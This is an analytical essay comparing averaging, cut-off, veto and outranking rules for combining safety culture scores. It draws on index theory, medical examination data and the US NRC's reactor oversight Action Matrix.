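Zimbabwe was one of those few. Its income per head was $176, barely above the lower bound of $163, so it scored about 0.01 for income. Its index was 0.14, the lowest in the world. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, cites Ravallion's calculation that Zimbabwe would have needed a life expectancy of 154 years to match the next-lowest country, the Democratic Republic of Congo, at 0.24. Much of this depends on the lower bound. With a bound of $100 and everything else unchanged, Zimbabwe's index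 would have been about 0.27. The same change would have added only 0.02 to an ordinary average.

If any component is 0, the geometric mean is 0 regardless of the other components. Anand gives the example of a country with scores of 0.5 for life expectancy, 0.4 for schooling and 0 for income. If its life expectancy score rises to 0.8, the ordinary average rises from 0.3 to 0.4, but the geometric mean stays at 0. The same would happen in a safety culture survey coded from 0 to 4 if a site scored 0 on one dimension.

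Anand's deeper objection is moral. Under the geometric mean, an extra year of life adds less to the index in a country with low income and little schooling than it would in a richer, better educated country with the same life expectancy. VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* attributes the drop in the value of longevity in poor countries to the new mean rather than to the new bounds alone. Anand thinks this lower value contradicts the principle that everyone has an equal claim to life, and recommends returning to the ordinary average.

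Ravallion's *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012) proposes a compromise, an index that still limits substitution but has less troubling exchange rates. According to *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution*, such an index does have more sensible exchange rates, but the official index produces more sensible rankings.

The moral objection is much weaker for safety culture. A year of life is valuable in itself, whatever the country's income, whereas a good procedure for learning from events is valuable because it improves safety, and it does so less when staff report few events. A rule that gives less credit for learning at a site with poor reporting may therefore be accurate. The objection about the lower bound still applies in full, and it is stronger for questionnaires than for income because questionnaire scores have no natural zero.

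### Penalties and caps

Another approach subtracts a penalty from the ordinary average when the scores are uneven. In the simplest version, the penalty is the standard deviation. Site B's standard deviation is 1.12, which lowers its result from 4 to 2.88. Subtracting 1 from every score doesn't change the standard deviation, so the penalty doesn't depend on where the scale starts.

Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean penalises unusual strength as well as unusual weakness. A site with 2.0 on all six dimensions scores 2.00. If it raises one dimension to 4.0, its score falls to 1.59, and if it raises that dimension to 5.0, its score falls to 1.38. The gentler Mazziotta–Pareto index instead subtracts the square of the standard deviation divided by the mean. It gives site B 3.69, but it has the same flaw, since raising the one good dimension from 4.0 to 5.0 lowers the other site's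 score from 2.10 to 2.00. Managers are unlikely to accept a rule under which improvement lowers the score. A penalty that counts only shortfalls below a fixed standard avoids the problem, because improving a dimension can never increase its shortfall.

A cap limits how far the total may rise above the weakest dimension. If the margin is one point, site B gets 2.50. The site then has a strong incentive to improve reporting, its weakest dimension, because each point gained there adds a full point to the total. This holds until reporting reaches 3.3, after which the average is lower than the cap and becomes the total.

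The drawback is that the other scores don't affect the total while the cap applies. Site B's other five scores could all fall from 4.5 to 2.7 and its total would still be 2.50. A regulator who tracked only the capped total would miss this decline. The margin is also a free choice, and with a margin of 2.5 instead of 1, the cap would have no effect on site B.

### Cut-offs, vetoes and the minimum

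A cut-off rule requires a minimum score on every dimension. Unlike a mean, it produces a decision directly, and recoding the scores does not change that decision as long as the pass marks are recoded in the same way. High scores on other dimensions cannot offset a score below the minimum, but the rule ignores differences between scores above it. If the pass mark is 3.0, a site with 3.0 on everything passes, while a site with 2.9 on one dimension and 5.0 on the rest fails. Site B could nearly double its reporting score, from 1.5 to 2.9, and still fail. Assessors can add a required average for this reason, as in the index tried on the detergent manufacturer in Tehran. Each additional cut-off also gives a sound organisation another chance to fail because of a measurement error.

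A veto applies only to named dimensions. Site B fails if reporting is one of them, but passes with an average of 4.00 if only leadership is named. The veto is therefore more lenient than a full set of cut-offs at the same level, and it does not protect against a failing that the people who chose the dimensions did not expect.

Bernard Roy built a different kind of veto into ELECTRE, a family of methods for comparing options on several criteria. As Roy (1991) explains in *The outranking approach and the foundations of electre methods*, one option outranks another if it is at least as good on dimensions that together carry enough weight, and if it doesn't fall behind on any dimension by more than a veto threshold. Site B is at least as good as site A on five of the six dimensions but 2.5 points behind on reporting. With a veto threshold of 2 points, site B does not outrank site A. Site A doesn't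 outrank site B either, since it is ahead on only one dimension.

The method therefore leaves the two sites unranked. This is inconvenient for anyone compiling a league table, but a single ranking would conceal how the sites differ. For licensing, a regulator can instead compare each site with a fixed standard. Suppose the standard is 3.5 on every dimension and the veto threshold is 1.5. Site B exceeds the standard on five dimensions but fails because its reporting score is 2.0 below the standard, a shortfall larger than the veto threshold.

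The minimum is the strictest rule in the table. It needs no weights, but it assumes that a given score is equally bad on every dimension, which is doubtful for questionnaires. An organisation that matched the British nuclear industry's 2023 means would score 3.44 overall, its mean for accountability, and its 4.40 for challenge could fall by almost a full point without changing the result. If people find it easier to agree with the questions about challenge, the rule will mostly measure accountability.

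### Two meanings of "non-compensatory"

The minimum and the pass-or-fail rules above are non-compensatory in the sense used so far. Decision theorists often use the term differently, which matters for anyone who borrows their methods.

In the classic definition, from Fishburn's *Noncompensatory Preferences* (1976), preferences are non-compensatory if the choice between two options depends only on which attributes favour each option, not on how much they favour it. Five dimensions favour site B and one favours site A, and under such preferences the choice would be the same if site B's reporting score were 3.9 instead of 1.5. An assessor who always goes with the majority of dimensions satisfies this definition and prefers site B. Ranking sites by their minimum score does not satisfy it, because the ranking depends on how low the scores are.

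Fishburn also proved that, if each attribute has at least three levels that people can tell apart in value, such preferences can produce a consistent ranking only if they work like alphabetical order. One attribute decides, and the next counts only when there is a tie. If reporting comes first, site A beats site B, which seems right, but a site with 4.1 for reporting and 1.0 for everything else would also beat site A. Fishburn thought that non-compensatory preferences were probably much less common than compensatory ones. Bouyssou (1986) later proposed four definitions along Fishburn's lines in *Some remarks on the notion of compensation in MCDM* (MCDM is multi-criteria decision making), so even within this tradition the term needs to be defined each time it is used.

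Research on country rankings takes a similar approach. Munda and Nardo (2009), in *Noncompensatory/nonlinear composite indicators for ranking countries*, argue for non-compensatory rules whose assumptions are fully explicit, and the OECD handbook gives a worked example of one such rule. The rule compares countries in pairs and gives each country the combined weight of the indicators on which it is ahead. It then selects the ranking with the most support across all pairs.

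With equal weights, this procedure gives site B five sixths of the weight and site A one sixth, so site B ranks first. An ordinary average would have produced a tie. The handbook acknowledges that this happens because the rule ignores the size of the differences. Ignoring size can be useful because it prevents one very high score from securing a high rank, but it also allows five modest advantages to outweigh a disastrous weakness.

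The choice between these rules can change rankings substantially. In the handbook's index of technological achievement, which covers 23 countries, South Korea ranks 5th under the ordinary average, 9th under the pairwise rule and 16th under the geometric mean. Belgium ranks 14th under the average, 17th under the pairwise rule and 9th under the geometric mean.

### Weights as exchange rates

The weights in an average set how large a gain on one dimension must be to offset a loss on another. They do not measure importance, because they depend on the units of the scores. Suppose reporting is twice as important as leadership, and an analyst converts the reporting scores from a scale of 1 to 5 to a scale of 0 to 100. One old point of reporting is now 25 new points. To keep the same trade-off, the analyst has to divide the weight on reporting by 25 relative to the weight on leadership, even though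 reporting is still twice as important.

The OECD handbook makes the same point with its technology index. Equal weights imply that a country can make up for a 2% drop in patents with a 2% increase in electricity consumption. Most people who agree that the two indicators are equally important would be surprised that this trade-off follows.

Averaging also requires the dimensions to be "preferentially independent", meaning that the rate at which one dimension offsets another does not depend on the levels of the rest. The handbook gives a counterexample from ecology, where several acidifying pollutants together harm plants far more than the sum of their separate effects. Safety culture probably violates the condition too, since better learning is likely to be worth more relative to better planning when staff report what goes wrong.

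Giving a critical dimension such as reporting a large weight lowers the score of a site that is bad at it, but also raises the score of a site that is good at nothing else. A veto has only the first effect. Site B's total is 4.5 − 3w, where w is the weight on reporting, so reporting would need more than half of the entire weight to bring the total below 3. At a weight of one half, a site with 5.0 for reporting and 1.0 for everything else also gets 3.0.

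When weights are meant to express importance, the handbook recommends rules such as pairwise ranking, in which a weight works like a number of votes. Even with this rule, no dimension should hold more than half the votes, because it would then decide every comparison alone.

An assessor who prefers an average should ask how many points of leadership would make up for one point lost on reporting. The answer may depend on which dimension is compensating for the other. *Multicriteria compensability analysis* (2001) describes a method that treats each pair of criteria twice, once with each as the one that compensates. Six dimensions require 30 separate judgements, which is tedious but possible. A regulator might decide that excellent reporting can make up for some weakness in planning, because staff will point out bad plans, but that excellent planning cannot make up for staff who don't report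 problems. If nothing would make up for failure on some dimension, no finite weight can express that judgement, and the dimension is critical.

### Choosing critical dimensions in advance

The main argument for naming critical dimensions before the assessment is that everyone's judgement is less trustworthy once the scores are known. The managers of site B then have a strong incentive to describe reporting as one dimension among six, and a regulator under pressure to keep the plant running may be persuaded. An inspector who already distrusts the management may just as sincerely conclude that reporting was critical all along. A list drawn up in advance binds all of them and tells organisations which weaknesses they cannot make up for elsewhere. US nuclear oversight, for example, treats the freedom to raise concerns as a separate category.

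Critics can fairly object that any list of dimensions that must each reach a pass mark is arbitrary. They can ask why reporting should be on the list but not questioning attitude, or why the pass mark is 3 rather than 2.8. Questionnaire scales have no natural point at which a culture becomes unsafe, and two panels of experts could easily write different lists.

Vetoes are not uniquely arbitrary, because averaging also involves arbitrary choices, though this doesn't help anyone decide what should be on the list of vetoes. As the OECD handbook points out, equal weights are still weights, and they may just conceal a lack of evidence for any others. The handbook also takes from the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem the lesson that no aggregation rule is perfect, and it accepts subjective choices if the whole process is transparent.

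Mousseau and Dias developed a way to calculate veto thresholds for the ELECTRE methods from examples. A decision maker states how certain pairs of options compare, and the procedure finds the thresholds that best reproduce those statements, with the other settings held fixed. A regulator could similarly give experienced inspectors a few dozen invented profiles of organisations, ask which ones they would accept, and derive the pass marks from their answers. The pass marks would then at least rest on stated judgements about whole organisations. They would also reflect the inspectors' errors, because the procedure fits their opinions, not accident rates.

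The exact pass mark often matters less than the objection implies. Site A passes and site B fails with any pass mark for reporting above 1.5 and up to 4.0, so a panel that chose 2.8 and a panel that chose 3.0 would reach the same decision on both sites. A regulator can check this in every case by raising and lowering the pass mark to see where the decision changes. If a small shift changes it, as it would for a site at 2.9, the regulator has good reason to gather more evidence before deciding.

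A harder problem is a serious weakness in a dimension that was not listed as critical. If site B scored 4.5 for reporting and 1.5 for work planning, it would pass a veto on reporting with an average of 4.00. A low cut-off for every dimension, such as 2.0, with a higher one for the critical dimensions, would fail that site too. However, a sound site could then fail because of an unreliable score on any one of the six dimensions.

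## How measurement error affects averages and cut-offs

A worked example is the easiest way to see how often a sound site fails a cut-off by chance, and how often a site with a serious failing passes on its average score.

Suppose assessors score six dimensions from 1 to 5 and the pass mark is 3.5. Each score has a standard error of 0.15, so about two thirds of scores land within 0.15 of the true value. (A survey of 36 people would have this standard error if their individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.9.) Assume for now that the errors follow a bell curve and are independent, so that scoring too low on one dimension doesn't make scoring too low on another more likely.

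### A sound site and a weak one

The sound site has a true score of 3.7 on all six dimensions. It fails a dimension if its score comes out more than 0.2 too low. Each score has a standard error of 0.15, so 0.2 is 1.33 standard errors, and a score falls that far below its true value 9.1% of the time. The site's chance of passing all six cut-offs is 0.909⁶, or 0.56, so it fails at least one about 44% of the time. The average of the six scores has a smaller standard error, 0.15 ÷ √6 = 0.061. An error of 0.2 is 3.27 of these standard errors, so the site's average falls below the cut-off only about 0.05% of the time.

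The weak site has a true score of 3.0 on one dimension and 3.9 on the other five. Its true average is 3.75, so an average rule fails it in about one survey in 40,000. A cut-off misses the weak dimension only if that dimension's score comes out at least 0.5 too high, which happens in about one survey in 2,500.

The cut-off's mistakes come from noise, so better measurement reduces them. With 400 respondents instead of 36, the standard error would be 0.045 and the sound site would almost never fail. More respondents would not make the weak site fail on its average, because its true average is above the pass mark.

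A decline in one dimension is also harder to detect in an average. Averaging six dimensions divides the decline by six but the noise only by √6, so detecting the decline with the same confidence takes six times as many respondents. *Decision-making with multiple correlated binary outcomes in clinical trials* (2019) likewise found that a rule combining two outcomes was less efficient than a rule using a single outcome when the treatment affected only one of them.

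False alarms matter more when weak sites are rare. Suppose 90 of 100 sites are like the sound one and 10 are like the weak one. Plain cut-offs would fail about 49 sites, 39 of them wrongly. A regulator who knew this would soon stop taking failed results seriously, including the 10 correct ones.

### Allowing for error, or measuring twice

One remedy is to fail a dimension only if its score plus 1.645 standard errors is below 3.5. With a standard error of 0.15, the score has to be below about 3.25. Under this rule, a dimension whose true score is exactly 3.5 fails 5% of the time. Another remedy is to repeat the survey and fail a dimension only if it scores below 3.5 both times. The table assumes the errors in the two surveys are independent.

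| | Plain cut-off | Cut-off with allowance | Below 3.5 on two surveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound site fails (3.7 on all six) | 44% | 0.9% | 5% |
| Weak dimension caught, true score 3.0 | Over 99.9% | 95% | 99.9% |
| Weak dimension caught, true score 3.2 | 98% | 64% | 96% |
| Weak dimension caught, true score 3.3 | 91% | 38% | 83% |

The allowance works very well in the original example, where it would fail about 10 of the 100 sites, fewer than one of them wrongly. But it avoids false alarms by letting milder failings through, and a dimension with a true score of 3.3 now passes more often than not. Measuring twice catches most of those failings, but it requires a second survey and produces a few more false alarms.

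The allowance also helps a site less when it is only just adequate. A site whose true score is 3.5 on all six dimensions still fails at least one of them 26% of the time, because each dimension has a separate 5% chance of failing. Raising the multiplier to about 2.39 would reduce this to 5%, but the rule would then flag the dimension at 3.0 only 83% of the time.

The allowance also makes it easier for a poorly measured site to pass. If only nine people answer instead of 36, the standard error doubles to 0.30 and the allowance doubles too. The dimension at 3.0 then passes about half the time. This gives managers who want to hide a problem an incentive to discourage people from answering. A regulator can prevent this by setting a minimum response rate and treating a site that misses it as unassessed rather than as a pass.

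### Errors that dimensions share

It is not very realistic to assume that errors are independent. For example, if the survey goes out in the week after a pay dispute, people may give lower scores on every dimension. The next table gives the same calculations when the errors on any two dimensions have a correlation of 0.5, and when all six dimensions share the same error.

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Identical errors |
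|---|---|---|---|
| Sound site fails a plain cut-off | 44% | 30% | 9% |
| Sound site fails a cut-off with allowance | 0.9% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Sound site fails on the average | 0.05% | 4% | 9% |
| Weak site fails on the average | 0.002% | 1.5% | 5% |

When errors are shared across dimensions, cut-offs produce fewer false alarms because low scores tend to occur in the same survey instead of being spread over several. One bad week, for example, can lower all six scores at once. Averaging produces more false alarms, because an error that affects every dimension doesn't cancel out. If the errors are identical across dimensions, the two rules fail the sound site equally often.

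So the average's advantage in reliability, which appears very large when errors are assumed to be independent, is much smaller when errors are shared. The average still passes the weak site at least 95% of the time. The cut-offs detect the weak dimension about as often as before, because detection depends on the error in a single score.

### Why the lowest score is too low

Reporting only the minimum also tends to understate the lowest true score. The error on any one dimension averages zero over many surveys, but the minimum is the score of whichever dimension came out lowest, and that is often the one with the most negative error.

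For six dimensions with equal true scores and independent errors, the measured minimum is on average 1.27 standard errors below the true one. The sound site's true minimum is 3.7, but its measured minimum averages 3.51, barely above the pass mark. With ten dimensions the bias grows to 1.54 standard errors, so a questionnaire that covers more dimensions makes the same site look worse. At a small site with the same true scores and six dimensions, a standard error of 0.30 would lower the average measured minimum to 3.32.

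The downward bias in the measured minimum almost disappears when one dimension is far below the rest, because that dimension has the lowest measured score nearly every time. The minimum can therefore rank sites in the wrong order. A site with 3.55 on one dimension and 4.5 on the other five has a measured minimum of about 3.55 on average, so it would tend to rank above the sound site even though its true minimum is 0.15 lower.

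A repeat survey can show improvement where there was none. If the sound site's lowest score is 3.51 and management launches a campaign on that dimension, its score will on average return to 3.7 in the next survey even if the campaign achieved nothing. A cap has the same bias as the minimum because it ties the total to the lowest score. A veto on a named dimension avoids this bias as long as the regulator named the dimension before anyone saw the scores.

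### Evidence from examinations

Examining boards have had to choose between averages and cut-offs for decades, and they have better data on the choice than exist for safety culture assessment. Testing specialists call a rule that requires candidates to reach a cut-off on every exam paper a conjunctive rule.

In *Combining Scores Based on Compensatory and Noncompensatory Scoring Rules*, Onishi, Park and colleagues (2018) applied both rules to the results of 251 doctors who took Japan's family medicine specialist examination between 2015 and 2017. The examination had four parts: clinical skills scored by physicians, communication scored by people acting as patients, a multiple-choice test and a portfolio of reports. Between 4% and 8% of candidates failed each part. If candidates had to pass all four parts, 47 (18.7%) failed, compared with 12 (4.8%) on a weighted total. The stricter rule would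 have failed about 23% if failures on different parts had been unrelated, but candidates who failed one part were more likely to fail another.

Onishi and colleagues estimated the reliability of the strict rule at 0.33 and that of the total at 0.86. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because the first figure measures how much repeated pass-or-fail decisions agree beyond chance, while the second measures the reliability of a score. The failure rates also don't show which rule was right, since nobody knows how competent the 47 doctors really were.

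Douglas and Mislevy (2010), in *Estimating Classification Accuracy for Complex Decision Rules Based on Multiple Scores*, describe a way to estimate how often decisions based on several test scores are correct despite measurement error. An analyst uses the known reliability of each test to infer how true scores are distributed, simulates new test results from them, and counts how often the simulated results and the true scores lead to the same decision.

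*The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components* (Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger, 2015) applies this method to 147 medical students in Heidelberg who had to pass two written examinations and one practical. All three examinations had respectable reliabilities, above 0.75. The paper estimates that 3.5% of the competent students would fail and 17% of the students below the standard would pass. The problem is the same as with the 100 sites: only 2.3% of students were below the standard, so only 36% of those who failed deserved to.

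Students in Heidelberg could also retake each part twice. If they learned nothing between attempts, wrongful failures would drop to 0.2%, but 53% of the students below the standard would pass. This is much worse than the effect of measuring a site twice, because a student needs only one lucky result in three attempts at each part. A regulator would make the same mistake by letting a site repeat its survey until it passes.

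*Testing in Higher Education* (Yocarini, 2019) makes the widest comparison. The University of Rotterdam had begun to let first-year psychology students offset low grades with high ones, and Yocarini used the grades of 821 of its students to simulate groups of 2,000. The simulations covered 144 combinations of test reliability, correlation between tests, number of tests and number of resits. Grades run from 1 to 10, and the figures are averages over all the combinations.

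| Rule | Qualified students who fail | Unqualified students who pass | All wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of at least 5.5 | 2% | 62% | 6% |
| Every test at least 5.5 | 31% | 21% | 24% |
| Average of at least 6.0 | 3% | 55% | 14% |
| Average of at least 6.0, every test at least 4.0 | 12% | 41% | 18% |
| Every test at least 6.0 | 37% | 14% | 17% |
| Average of at least 6.5 | 5% | 44% | 23% |
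| Every test at least 6.5 | 42% | 7% | 10% |

As expected, strict rules fail more qualified students than averages do but pass fewer unqualified ones. Which is more accurate depends on the pass mark. The average makes fewer wrong decisions at 5.5 but more at 6.5, because so few students truly reach 6.5 in every test that the strict rules, which fail nearly everyone, are seldom wrong.

Yocarini judges each rule by its own standard, so in the middle column an "unqualified" student under an average is one whose true average is too low. Passing a student with a good average but a very poor grade in statistics counts as correct. If a regulator believes that reporting is a critical dimension, these figures understate how often an average leads to the wrong decision.

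Yocarini also cites a 1962 proof by the psychometrician Frederic Lord that separate cut-offs on noisy scores are not the best way to decide, even when the true standard is a separate cut-off for each test. When dimensions are correlated, scores of 4.5 on five of them make it more likely that a 3.4 on the sixth is due to measurement error. If the failing is real, the high scores don't make up for it.

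Many examinations use a mixed rule. *Development and validation of a simulation-based assessment of operative competence* reports a trial in which 13 surgical trainees performed eight simulated procedures. Nine passed on their total score, and the same number passed when they also had to pass at least half of the procedures. Only one trainee passed all eight. The trial is small enough to be only an illustration, but it suggests that the number of people who pass under a mixed rule depends heavily on the minimum it sets.

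*Use of Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE)* describes a training course in Nigeria on fitting hormonal contraceptive devices. Trainees must score 80% on ordinary steps and 100% on critical ones. Those who get a critical step wrong receive further teaching before they try again, and this teaching is a better reason to allow a second attempt than the hope of better luck.

The percentages from examinations don't apply to safety culture assessments, because a site's score comes from many respondents rather than one candidate, and a site may have more to gain from manipulating its result than a candidate does.

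### What each rule rewards

The calculations so far assume that the rule doesn't change anyone's behaviour. Yocarini makes the same assumption about students but acknowledges that they may adapt.

Averaging encourages managers to pursue the points that are easiest to gain. An hour's training will probably get more employees to agree that they know how to file a report. Convincing them that nobody will punish them for filing one could take years, and each point gained would add no more to the average. But averaging also gives managers a reason to keep improving dimensions that are already adequate, while a cut-off gives them no reason to go beyond the pass mark.

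The main attraction of cut-offs is that they direct effort to the weakest dimension, but managers may put that effort into changing the answers instead of fixing the problem. Suppose a supervisor tells a crew that one more bad result on reporting will close the plant. If a fifth of the staff respond by raising their reporting answers by two points, a true score of 3.0 would be measured as 3.4. A plain cut-off would then detect the failing 75% of the time instead of almost always, and a cut-off with the allowance for error would detect it only 16% of the time. Under an average, the same pressure would raise the overall score by only 0.07, so managers would have little reason to apply it.

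Such pressure is most likely to work where employees are already afraid to speak up, so a strict rule on reporting may be least reliable at the sites it is meant to identify.

Repeating the survey does not solve this, because a frightened crew will give the same answers the second time. Assessors need evidence whose errors have a different cause. If a site scores 4.2 for reporting but the number of reports has halved since a disciplinary case, somebody should find out why. Interviews also help, particularly if outsiders conduct them and choose whom to speak to. Regulators can also reduce the temptation to give false answers by attaching fewer consequences to the score, as ONR does by withholding attributable inventory results from its own inspectors.

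False alarms also do much less harm if failing a cut-off leads to interviews. The sound site has a 44% chance of failing, but it would then lose a few days rather than its licence.

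## How nuclear regulators and operators combine safety culture findings

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rates individual problems at a plant by how much they matter for safety, and separately counts problems that may have a cultural cause. It doesn't give plants a total score for safety culture. The two procedures aggregate findings differently, so a plant can do well under one and badly under the other. The NRC usually responds to a bad result by sending more inspectors, and shuts a plant only when the result is extreme.

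The NRC started its present system, the Reactor Oversight Process, in 2000. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) reports that critics had found the previous system inconsistent, highly subjective and opaque. The new system relies on thresholds that operators and the public can look up.

### Colours and columns

The NRC draws on its inspectors' findings and on performance indicators that operators report every quarter. This evidence covers seven areas, which the NRC calls cornerstones, including the readiness of safety systems, emergency preparedness and workers' exposure to radiation. Inspection Manual Chapter 0305, *Operating Reactor Assessment Program*, reissued on 14 May 2026, sets out the rules for combining the results.

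Each finding or indicator has a colour. Green means very low safety significance, White low, Yellow moderate and Red high. The colour reflects what a problem means for the safety of the plant, not what it reveals about the people who work there. A table called the Action Matrix then converts the colours into one of five columns:

| Column | Results that lead to it | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
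| 1 | All Green, apart from any White findings that the operator identified itself | Routine inspection |
| 2 | One or more other White results | An extra inspection of how the operator analysed the causes |
| 3 | One Yellow | A broader inspection, which also considers whether safety culture contributed |
| 4 | Several Yellow or one Red | A much broader inspection, a meeting with the commissioners and written commitments |
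| 5 | Unacceptable performance overall | An order to shut down |

Up to column 4, the worst colour determines the column, except that two Yellow results have the same effect as one Red. Green results never offset worse ones.

Averaging the results could rank plants in the opposite order from the Action Matrix. If an analyst numbered the colours from 0 for Green to 3 for Red, a plant with 19 Green results and one Red would average 0.15, while a plant with 16 Green and four White would average 0.20. The plant with the Red result would look better by this measure, but the Action Matrix puts it in column 4 and the other plant in column 2.

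Column 5 depends on judgement rather than a count. NRC has to decide whether it still has reasonable assurance that the operator can and will protect the public. The manual's examples of when that assurance may be lost include repeated serious violations and a pattern of managers failing to fix significant problems. NRC generally expects a plant to pass through column 4 first, but doesn't require it.

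Good results also don't cancel earlier bad ones. If an indicator turns White in one quarter and returns to Green in the next, NRC opens a White finding in its place, which stays open until inspectors are satisfied with the operator's response. In one example from the manual, a plant's Yellow finding closes in the middle of the first quarter, and inspectors then identify another problem in March, which NRC later rates Yellow. NRC counts both findings from 1 January, so the plant goes into column 4. The plant has to fulfil its written commitments before it can leave column 4, even if it has no open findings. NRC's reason is that real improvement typically takes longer than several quarters.

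The chapter also describes a plant moving to column 4 because a cornerstone has stayed degraded for more than five consecutive quarters, but the chapter's criteria for that column don't include this condition.

The NRC leaves some results out of the total. When one underlying problem produces both a bad indicator and a bad finding, the NRC normally counts only the one that leads to the more serious column. It also excludes certain old design faults if the operator found them through a voluntary review and they don't reflect how the operator works today.

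The matrix comes closest to offsetting in its treatment of White findings that the operator identified itself. Diligence in looking for problems cancels only the bad result it uncovered. Good performance elsewhere, such as an excellent emergency drill, does not offset a White finding about a pump. The credit affects the column and the size of the inspection, but the operator must still make repairs, and inspectors still review how it dealt with the problem.

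NRC's executive director may also approve stronger or weaker action than is prescribed for a plant's column. The plant still stays in its column and NRC publishes the reasons, which keeps the director's discretion separate from the result of the rule.

### Why White results no longer add up

Until 2026, a plant could have up to two White results in a performance area and stay in column 2, but a third moved it to column 3, as a single Yellow did (Gavrilas, 2025). The three performance areas, which group the cornerstones, are reactor safety, radiation safety and security. In *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process*, Gavrilas, then the NRC's executive director, recommended that multiple White results no longer move a plant to column 3. Gavrilas also recommended the exemption for White findings that operators identify themselves. The commissioners agreed to both in January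 2026.

The next table shows the effect on a plant whose other results are all Green. The operator identified the problems itself only in the second row.

| Results in one performance area | Earlier rule | Rule since 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two White | Column 2 | Column 2 |
| One White that the operator identified | Column 2 | Column 1 |
| Three White | Column 3 | Column 2 |
| Six White | Column 3 | Column 2 |
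| One Yellow | Column 3 | Column 3 |
| Two Yellow | Column 4 | Column 4 |

The staff mainly argued that a White result represents a specific, fairly low level of risk, so each one should lead to its own proportionate response, however many there are, as with Green results. The column 2 inspection already expands when a plant has several White findings. Gavrilas added that no plant had reached column 3 through accumulated White results since 2015, and that avoiding the larger inspection would free staff for other work. Congress and the president had also told the NRC to make its oversight more efficient.

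The same paper lists the drawbacks. A plant with persistent problems might stay in column 2 longer than it should. NRC would also lose an independent check on whether safety culture had contributed to the problems, which is part of the column 3 inspection. The staff suggested that inspectors could instead use a procedure for following up concerns about the safety-conscious work environment, the US nuclear term for a workplace where employees feel free to raise safety concerns and managers deal with them. But a plant can have poor planning or careless maintenance even when its employees feel free to speak up.

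Three of the five commissioners supported the change, as their written votes and NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2026) show. *Commissioner Nieh's comments on SECY-25-0045* (2025) argued that the oversight process was never meant to be predictive, and that inspectors stationed at the plants could spot a decline.

The other two commissioners objected. Crowell, in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-25-0045*, wrote that three White findings in one performance area suggest a decline that needs more oversight, and that the lack of such cases since 2015 might mean the programme was working. Marzano, in *Commissioner Marzano's comments on SECY-25-0045*, thought the decision premature and wanted to see NRC's other planned changes first. He reasoned that if White findings that operators identify themselves no longer count, three that do count may be a better sign of trouble than three were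 before.

The absence of cases since 2015 is weak evidence for abolishing the rule. Gavrilas counted 84 findings worse than Green from 2015 to 2024. Spread at random over about 55 US sites, that is 0.15 per site per year. The chance that a given site would get three or more in one year is then about 1 in 1,900, which implies only 0.3 cases across all sites in the whole decade. Requiring all three to be White and in the same performance area makes it rarer still. (The calculation leaves out performance indicators, which would raise the figure somewhat.)

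So if White findings were unrelated accidents, one would expect an empty record. If a plant did collect three, they would probably have some common cause, which the old rule was supposed to detect. The empty record also weakens the efficiency argument, because a rule that sent no plants to column 3 for ten years led to no column 3 inspections.

The staff's best reply is that losing such a rarely used rule matters little, and that NRC can still order more inspection by departing from the matrix. This is true, but somebody has to propose the departure after the findings are known and the executive director has to approve it, neither of which the old rule required.

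### Thresholds for safety culture

The Action Matrix is mostly about the consequences of problems. To follow their causes, NRC also links findings to three cross-cutting areas: human performance, problem identification and resolution (how well a plant finds and fixes its own faults), and the safety-conscious work environment. Enough findings in one area make a theme. The thresholds are:

| Area | Period | What makes a theme |
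|---|---|---|
| Human performance | 12 months | 20 findings |
| Problem identification and resolution | 12 months | 12 findings |
| Safety-conscious work environment | 18 months | One finding that is not isolated, a chilling-effect letter, or certain enforcement over discrimination |

A finding about the work environment is "not isolated" if it affects more than one person, such as several members of a shift crew. The NRC sends a chilling-effect letter when it is concerned that employees may be afraid to raise safety issues. The enforcement condition covers discrimination cases at the three highest severity levels and confirmatory orders that involve discrimination. Meeting any one of these three conditions is enough.

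A plant can have 30 findings, 19 in human performance and 11 in problem identification and resolution, without having a theme, while another plant has a theme because of a single finding that a supervisor's threats have stopped a maintenance crew from reporting faults.

There is a good case for this, though it seems lopsided. Thirty findings show that a plant has plenty to fix, while the finding about the crew, like site B's low score for reporting, is a reason to doubt that anyone knows how much the second plant has to fix.

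The first plant's result is harder to defend. One more finding in either human performance or problem identification and resolution would give it a theme. NRC adds up findings within an area but not across areas, so a plant with 20 human performance findings and nothing else has a theme, while the first plant, with 30 findings, does not. The rule also ignores severity, so 20 Green findings are enough for a theme, even though Green findings have no effect on a plant's column.

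A plant's column depends on the colours, not on themes, so the second plant could have a theme in its work environment and still be in column 1. The low threshold therefore determines only how soon NRC formally raises the matter, and isn't a veto on operating the plant.

NRC also takes longer to act on themes in the work environment than in the other areas. It checks for themes twice a year. If a theme in human performance or problem identification appears in three consecutive reviews, NRC opens a "cross-cutting issue", which is a formal statement of concern. For the work environment, it waits for a fourth review, and may hold off even then if the operator is making enough progress. NRC says such problems take longer to correct. This is plausible, but it means that the area with the lowest threshold for a theme also has the longest wait before a formal statement of concern.

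### Are the thresholds in the right place?

Themes are rare. Gavrilas reports that under the thresholds NRC adopted in 2015, plants reached a theme 12 times at the level of a whole area and six times at the level of narrower "aspects", which NRC has since abolished. NRC opened only two cross-cutting issues in that period, one of them about the work environment. The threshold before 2015, four findings with the same aspect, would have produced 89 themes.

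The staff concluded that operators generally correct these problems without NRC having to open an issue. About half of the 89 would have lasted for only one review, which is consistent with that conclusion but also with chance. A plant that usually has three findings of one kind will sometimes have four and then go back to three, even if its managers do nothing. Some inspectors disagreed with the staff and thought the thresholds were too high for the programme to be effective.

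There is some evidence that themes give warning, and it is better than the evidence for most safety culture thresholds. An earlier NRC review found that plants that reached the thresholds were at least twice as likely as others to move out of column 1. They were also nearly twice as likely to have a precursor event, an event that could be a step towards a serious accident, within the next year. But the risk of a precursor event is small, so most plants with a theme still don't have one. A plant with many findings of every kind will also tend both to reach a theme and to get a White finding, so themes could appear to give warning even if counting causes adds nothing to counting findings.

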